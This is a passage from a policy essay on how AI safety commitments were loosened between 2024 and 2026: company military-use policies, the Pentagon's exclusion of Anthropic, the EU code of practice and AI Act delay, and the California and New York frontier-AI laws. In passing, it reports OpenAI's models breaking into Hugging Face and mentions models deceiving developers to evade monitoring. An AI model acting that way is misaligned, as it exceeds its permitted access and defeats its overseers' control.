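Meta was more open about its change. In a blog post titled *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then its president of global affairs, announced that the US government and its contractors could use Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models, for national security. He argued that this would promote global security and help the United States win the race for AI leadership. NDTV reported that Meta kept the general ban in place for everyone else. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Llama for the routine task of summarising aircraft maintenance documents,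 while Scale AI, a defence contractor, was adapting it for work such as planning operations.

Google made its pledge in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025 and published a blog post the same day. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, used screenshots to show that a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" was gone. Google answered their questions by sending them the blog post. In it, two senior executives cited a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape (Fortune, 2025) and said the technology had evolved since 2018 (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025).

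### Were the changes justified?

A ban on "military" use depends on who the customer is, regardless of how they use the software. Read literally, OpenAI's old policy would have stopped an army hospital from summarising patients' notes. The DARPA project was a real example, since it was meant to protect software that civilians also rely on. Because OpenAI kept its ban on developing weapons, it could say it had removed only the part that blocked harmless work.

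The companies' other main argument is that democracies need good AI to defend themselves. If hostile states will put AI into their armed forces anyway, a company that refuses to help its own government doesn't keep AI out of war, and may leave the democracy weaker. This is more than an excuse for companies that want contracts without limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) turned the Pentagon down but still wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

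Another argument against such bans concerns accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a software company's terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a company is free to decline military business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

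Critics reply that the companies removed more than these arguments required. OpenAI could have exempted cybersecurity work by name. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the new policy was vague and didn't make clear how OpenAI would enforce it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in June 2025, 17 months after the deletion, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". The need to permit harmless uses doesn't explain a contract covering warfighting, though the prototypes may not have been weapons.

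The overbreadth argument is weakest for Google, because its pledge covered only weapons, certain kinds of surveillance and other harmful technologies. It would not have stopped anyone from summarising maintenance documents. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had swapped a specific promise for vague language. The phrase "due diligence" describes how Google will decide but doesn't rule out any product.

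The case for defending democracies doesn't show which military uses are acceptable. Someone can fully accept it and still think that a chatbot shouldn't choose whom to kill. OpenAI's old rule was too broad and needed changing, but deleting it was probably the wrong fix. Google may have been right to change its policy, but the change mostly reflected a new view of what it was willing to build, not a better way of keeping its 2018 promise.

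### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic opened its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies in the same month as Meta, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public record of what happened next. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

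In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

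On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that language. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential.

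Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, had written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat because it might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

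### What the other companies accepted

Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI had already agreed to an "all lawful use" clause and removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI accepted the same clause in early February for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, but supplied the ordinary version of ChatGPT, with its usual safeguards.

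On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon for the use of its system on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company shares both of Anthropic's limits and has added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bans the use of OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons on its own only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of these required human control, the contract's wording would not forbid that use.

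OpenAI replied that the contract ties the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change. It also relied on practical barriers, since it runs the models in its own cloud arrangement with its own safety filters, while fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. These barriers could protect better than Anthropic's contract, which depended entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document in which the Pentagon asked for a version with "minimal refusal rates".

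By 1 May, eight companies had agreements to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Google's agreement allowed its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News.

### Where the dispute stands

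The government had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its supplier, but she did not accept that it could punish one this broadly.

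The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

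The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force for now, and a court win for the company might come too late to matter much to the military. In September, officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Did one company's move ease the next?

The first three changes show little evidence of a slope from one company to the next, although the order of events looks like one. Meta and Google justified their changes by citing security and competition, not OpenAI's example. In an attitude-altering slope, OpenAI's deletion would have persuaded people that military work was acceptable, and somebody would probably have cited that deletion.

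The evidence is better for 2026. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" its concerns. The more suppliers accepted his terms, the more easily the Pentagon could do without the one that refused. At OpenAI, some employees thought it was important to serve the military to avoid giving xAI's model, Grok, an advantage, though Albergotti's only source for this was one person familiar with the discussions. In both cases, other companies' concessions made refusal look more harmful to the company or less useful.

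But loosening restrictions still drew opposition. After OpenAI's classified deal, users backed Anthropic and pushed the Claude app above ChatGPT to first place in the App Store, The Decoder reported. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Anthropic's refusal had probably made OpenAI's acceptance look worse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief supporting Anthropic filed by employees of OpenAI and Google, so some people inside the companies that had agreed to the terms still did not see them as normal.

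Much of the rest has a common cause. The four companies had similar contracts with the same customer, and each would have faced the same clause under Hegseth's January order, whatever the others had done. The change of president can't explain all of the policy changes, since OpenAI deleted its ban under Joe Biden and Meta announced its exception the day before the 2024 election. By then, though, the military was already interested in AI and the companies wanted its business.

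OpenAI's decisions are the strongest candidate for a cost-lowering slope, because each step removed an obstacle to the next. Deleting its ban on military use in 2024 made possible the "discussions" it said it wanted. The 2025 warfighting contract would have broken the old published policy. In 2026, OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" after months of deliberation over whether its employees would tolerate this. If their tolerance was uncertain even then, the same proposal would probably have failed in January 2024.

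OpenAI may have deleted its ban on military use because it already wanted military contracts. If so, the deletion did not cause its later decision to pursue them. Only internal records from 2023 and 2024 could rule this out. Anthropic also loosened its terms for the military in stages, under pressure from the same customer, but refused the last step despite a threat to much of its business.

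## The European Union's code of practice and the delay of its AI Act

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use without needing anyone else's consent. European rules on AI are harder to change because more people have to agree. Even so, both the EU's code of practice for advanced models and its AI Act became looser in some respects between 2024 and 2026, the code while it was still a draft and the Act after it had become law.

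### The Act and the code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. One part covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Makers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. Another part covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or built into medical devices.

The Act describes model makers' duties only briefly, and the code fills in the detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Others must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

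Thirteen independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led work on the safety chapter wrote that they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

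The experts published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), followed on 10 July 2025.

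### From the first draft to the final text

| Provision | First draft | Final text | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four, without discrimination | Looser |
| Outside assessment | "Sufficient" independent testing before release | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | More precise, with exceptions |
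| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By the release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Looser |
| Publication | Framework and safety reports, with redactions | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Looser |
| Serious incidents | Report them and near misses "without undue delay" | Report incidents within 2 to 15 days | Tighter on deadlines, looser on near misses |
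| Revising the company's framework | Annual review | Annual review or sooner, with a changelog for each update | Tighter |

**The list of risks.** The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft moved automated AI research into a broader category, "loss of human oversight". The drafters said they wanted a clear list that still left companies flexibility to identify other risks. The compulsory list in the final text no longer included discrimination.

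The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the definition may not cover discrimination, which much weaker models can also cause. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the drafters had applied this definition too narrowly, making privacy risks optional and leaving out environmental ones. The final text partly met this objection by requiring companies to consider privacy, discrimination and the environment when they look for further risks, but they need to act only on risks that meet the definition.

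In July 2025, the code kept manipulation on its compulsory list of risks, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework that April.

The code's first draft didn't say how much independent testing was "sufficient". The second required outside assessors only for risks where a company lacked expertise or couldn't show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market. The drafters explained that companies feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" and thought the field of outside assessment was too immature, while others wanted compulsory testing.

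The third draft reversed the default, requiring companies to obtain outside assessments unless a model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies still called this burdensome. The final text still requires outside evaluation by default, but only for tests of the model, whereas the third draft covered the wider risk assessment. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

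The exception for similar models could lead to a vagueness slope if a company compared each new model with the last one it had exempted. The code requires companies to justify the comparison to the AI Office, which should limit the drift if officials check which model was chosen for comparison as well as how similar the two are.

The code's first draft required companies to send the AI Office a safety report before deciding to release a model, and it had to be the same report they used internally. The second draft required the report only by the time of release. The drafters said companies worried that an earlier deadline would suggest they needed approval. They also dropped the rule about using the same report, because some respondents had warned that legal departments might start vetting staff research into risks. The reason is plausible, but the change also makes it easier for a company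 to tell the regulator less than it tells its own managers.

The code's publication requirements loosened over successive drafts. The second draft allowed existing documents, such as system cards, to replace full safety reports, after companies complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The drafters also presented redactions for commercially sensitive information as a concession, although the first draft had already allowed them on almost identical terms. The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess and reduce risk, and the final text asks for summaries under the same condition.

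The rules on incidents became more demanding in most respects. Under the final text, companies must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. They must keep their records for at least five years, compared with 12 months in the second draft. They no longer have to report each near miss, a duty the second draft had already reduced to an encouragement, but a near miss can require them to review their framework.

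The second draft called for companies to review their frameworks every six months. The final text returns to the first draft's 12 months but requires an earlier review if a company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate. The review must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. The second draft also required companies to give the AI Office their reviews within five business days. The final text's five-day rule covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention the reviews.

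The AI Office sees an update only after the company has approved it. Zhu points out that the changelog doesn't have to identify each changed commitment. The company also doesn't have to publish the changelog in full.

A framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever makers of the most advanced models accept as the best methods at the time. If all of them abandoned a safeguard, it might no longer be best practice, and a framework without it would be easier to defend. The definition of "state-of-the-art" also refers to the forefront of research, so companies couldn't lower the standard just by agreeing among themselves. But if no company still used the safeguard, a regulator would have to argue for it from research alone.

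The second draft included numerical targets, such as giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The third draft removed them all, and the drafters said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

### Who influenced the code

Companies could influence the code at every stage. According to the second and third drafts, the experts held workshops for model makers, in addition to the surveys and working groups open to a wider range of participants. An investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, based on interviews and lobbying papers, concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025).

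A repost of Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The same month, campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

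Other groups had access too. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that its expert, Catelijne Muller, presented the organisation's views to the drafters several times. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the inclusive process but said its speed and technical difficulty were barriers to taking part.

The clearest evidence of company influence is in the second draft, where the drafters attribute several changes to companies' concerns. However, some of those concerns were reasonable, and the companies didn't get everything they wanted. The drafters rejected some participants' request to make outside assessment entirely voluntary.

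These changes also differ from Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, because the first draft never bound anyone. The experts warned in it that measures might be "added, removed, or modified", and they may have started with more than they expected to keep. If they had published the final text first, companies would have the same duties now, and nobody would call the text a retreat.

One concession in a draft can still make the next more likely. The publication requirement is the best possible example, since it became steadily less demanding, but the same companies objected throughout and could have won the later concession without the earlier one. The requirement for outside assessment doesn't fit the pattern, because the third draft restored part of what had been removed in the second.

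### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but relies on standards to turn these requirements into tests engineers can run. The European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering them. The Commission argued that without standards, companies would face needless costs and uncertainty. Some countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

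The Commission wanted the duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The change took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

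| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The fixed dates remove an incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's plan, companies that helped write them could have gained time by working slowly, at least until the final deadline.

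The main objection is that people will go without the Act's protection for longer, for example when an employer uses AI to reject their job application. Some will go without it for much longer than 16 months, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly or a public authority uses them. A company that launches a hiring system in 2027 may therefore never have to make that version comply. More than 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights.

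Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on lobbying over EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That total doesn't separate out what they spent on the delay. European manufacturers and AI companies had also publicly asked for a pause.

### Did one delay lead to another?

The missing standards were a problem, but they didn't make this delay inevitable. The code of practice was also late. It was due by 2 May 2025 and arrived on 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. The EU was still able to keep to that date, partly because the Commission's powers to enforce those duties would start only a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The high-risk standards were much further behind schedule, and many more companies needed them, but the EU could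 have tried the same approach by starting the high-risk duties on time and enforcing them later.

The delay also covers duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, so the need for standards explains only part of it. The rest is easier to explain by pressure from companies and the Commission's wish to cut costs.

The delay probably does not fit the definition of a slippery slope, which requires an outcome that lawmakers would have rejected at the outset. During negotiations on the original Act, the member states wanted to give companies 36 months before most of the duties began. The final Act gave them 24, and the amended law gives them 40 for the listed uses, only slightly more than many governments would once have accepted.

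In April 2025 the EU postponed its rules on companies' sustainability reports through what it called a "stop-the-clock" directive. Companies soon asked it to stop the clock on the AI Act too. Their use of the phrase suggests that the first delay made the second easier to request, but it doesn't show that the first delay changed the result. The Commission refused to pause the Act in July and changed its position only four months later, when the standards were still missing.

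The bigger risk is another postponement. A company that paid to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing by it, while one that waited saved money. If both learn from this, fewer companies will be ready in December 2027, and more will want another delay. This would be a cost-lowering slope, because fewer companies would have already paid to comply, so a second delay would anger fewer of them. The evidence for a slope will be much stronger if the standards are late again and supporters of another delay cite the 2026 one as a precedent. By early December 2026, the EU had not postponed the high-risk duties a second time.

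The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. It banned AI "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added it to the Commission's original proposal after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the start of the year.

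The ban suggests that reopening a law can also strengthen it. It may also have reduced any momentum the delay created toward further weakening, since both sides won something. But it does not help a job applicant whom a high-risk system wrongly rejects. The ban could also have made the delay easier to pass, by giving legislators who disliked it a reason to vote for the whole package.

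## From SB 1047 to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York did most of their loosening before any law took effect, whereas the EU delayed a law already in force. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter law that took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

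### What each text requires

The table compares the version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* that Newsom vetoed (California Legislature, 2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) with two versions of RAISE: the *Responsible AI safety and education act* that New York's legislature passed (New York State Senate, 2025) and the text that replaced it (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
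|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release at "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down promptly | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and implement | Publish and follow, "in detail" |
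| After a material change | Republish within 30 days | Republish with a justification within 30 days | Republish | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" roughly as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the original RAISE Act as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A full shutdown meant stopping a model's training and turning off every copy the developer controlled.

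SB 1047 also went furthest on liability. California's attorney general could have sued for damages as well as penalties, and courts could have considered the quality of a developer's safety framework when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 53 leaves liability law unchanged.

The maximum penalties differ widely. For a first violation, a company that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $50 million under SB 1047 and $10 million under the original RAISE Act. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any company that must have a framework, because the duty applies only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

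But SB 1047 allowed these fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 is lighter overall but stricter in this respect, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework even if nobody was hurt.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, a developer had to report when a model acted on its own or its controls critically failed, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

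OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, injuring nobody as far as is known. The incident would probably have been reportable under the older definition, but under SB 53 it would be reportable only if the models' behaviour fits the narrow rule on deception. The amended RAISE Act combines New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's narrower definition.

### Who asked for the changes

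SB 1047 originally required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, and created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should let companies write their own plans and hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed.

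The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted many of these changes in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the main ones:

- "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance".
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing state agency took over its main duties.
- Penalties for developers now required harm or an imminent threat.
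- Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training a model.
- Start-ups and larger companies got rid of a rule on uniform pricing.

Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors had to follow binding rules. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some members of Congress still opposed it. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility but saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

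Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly explain what he signed a year later. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. It did drop SB 1047's condition that training cost more than $100 million.

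SB 53 began as a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise him on AI, and their final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then added safety frameworks and other disclosure rules to SB 53.

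Legislators weakened the bill again on 29 August and by 5 September. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Wiener's spokesperson said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener couldn't recall many of the details two weeks later, so the public record doesn't show who asked for which change. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September.

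Several of Anthropic's requests that failed in 2024 match the law California adopted in 2025:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after amendment | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days to report incidents | Refused | 15 days |
| No duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Refused | No such duty |
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Liability if a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe | Partly met | No such rule |

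The last row is the most revealing because Anthropic had proposed liability to balance letting companies write their own plans. It warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 requires companies to follow their plans, but it doesn't require the plans to be adequate.

### What SB 53 requires when a company changes its framework

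SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. This wording gives companies a lot of discretion. For example, a company could presumably comply by stating that it rarely uses outside assessors.

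The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". The law also doesn't require advance notice or approval, and Zhu points out that a justification need not list what changed. A separate rule bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Suppose the hypothetical company that promised outside tests for every model changes "we will" to "we aim to" on 1 March. It has until 31 March to publish the new wording and its reasons. If it released a model without outside tests in February, it broke the law, and the later edit doesn't undo that. If it releases one in April, it has probably complied. It is unclear whether it would comply if it released one on 10 March, when the public can still see only the old promise.

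Companies may also keep separate documents for legal purposes. Zhu describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is distinct from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days, almost in the words of the statute. The changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the hosting site, so readers can't check the changelog against them. If only the legal document counts under SB 53, a company could loosen its better-known policy without triggering the duty to justify the change.

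### New York starts from California's text

The original RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators had already softened it a little before passing it. An earlier New York State Senate print required safety plans to "specify" reasonable protections, while the version that passed required companies to "describe" them.

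Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also mentions pressure from the technology industry. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the fullest account of the negotiations, reports that Hochul's opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word and that legislators at first refused to accept it.

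They eventually won back the 72-hour deadline. They also secured a new office to oversee the law and a requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it. But they lost the ban on unsafe releases and a definition based on computing costs that would have covered well-funded start-ups with little revenue. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

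This is better evidence of a slippery slope than most of the company revisions, because New York's governor used text that California's compromise had created. Drafting a replacement for RAISE from scratch would have taken more work, and she could present SB 53 as a law that a large state had already accepted. That would make this a cost-lowering slope, and perhaps an attitude-altering one. Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the Assembly, said some in the industry were treating SB 53 as the "ceiling" for AI safety law.

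However, without SB 53 as a model, Hochul might have demanded the same cuts or vetoed the bill. Newsom had no such model in 2024, and he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 may therefore have weakened New York's law while making it more likely to be enacted.

### Did the baseline fall?

On one reading, legislators kept starting from the last compromise. Wiener weakened SB 1047 to win support, but it failed anyway. He then introduced a bill with no general duty of care, and New York replaced its own stronger bill with one based on his. Between 2024 and 2026, the argument shifted from whether companies could release a dangerous model to how they should describe their precautions.

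The sequence is less tidy than this suggests. SB 53 began with almost none of SB 1047's safety rules and gained some before losing others. New York's legislature passed its ban on unsafe releases nine months after Newsom's veto, so the veto hadn't persuaded legislators there to seek weaker rules. Companies also wanted much the same things in 2024 and 2025, and both governors could veto a bill they disliked, so steady pressure could explain most of the changes in California.

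On the other reading, SB 53 should be compared with the law in force before it, because SB 1047 never took effect. Until January 2026, a developer could ignore or rewrite its framework without breaking any California law written to prevent this. Now it can be fined for ignoring the framework, and it must explain any material change. SB 1047 would have required it to provide the new text but not to explain the change.

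A narrow law can also make a broader one easier to pass. New York's office can make rules, consider further reporting requirements, recommend changes to the law and charge large developers for its running costs. Once the office exists, adding a duty will be easier than it would have been in 2025. The amendments to RAISE also lowered one threshold, so the law now covers risks to more than 50 people, while the original required at least 100 casualties.

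Both readings are right about the texts, since SB 53 gives people more protection than they had before but less than SB 1047 would have. The strongest evidence that one loosening led to another is Hochul's use of SB 53, though New York might otherwise have had no law.

### Power, money and Washington

Dropping the Frontier Model Division may have had a lasting political effect, because a dedicated regulator would have had staff, expertise and a reason to argue for stronger rules. The amended SB 1047 kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but SB 53 has no equivalent. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions that determine who is covered. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, which stops local lawmakers who might have gone further. These changes fit a political-power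 slope, but they have not yet led to any later loosening in California.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the act soon after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge RAISE. There is no clear sign that federal officials pushed harder because the states had given ground, which would suggest momentum. The states' concessions could have had the opposite effect, since two similar laws make it harder to complain about a patchwork of state rules.

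Campaign spending is a more direct way to change who makes the next decision. In the November 2026 midterms, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, the news site Transformer reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. If AI companies' money had defeated the supporters of strict laws, other legislators would have had good reason to avoid the subject. If momentum matters here, it should now favour stricter laws.

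The elections are weak evidence about AI itself, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and Transformer thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races. Still, they count against the idea that the industry's earlier wins had made it look unbeatable. As of early December, three federal proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* would regulate advanced AI without overriding stronger state laws. One would require government approval before release, which SB 1047 never did. All three would need to get past President Trump.

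### Enforcement so far

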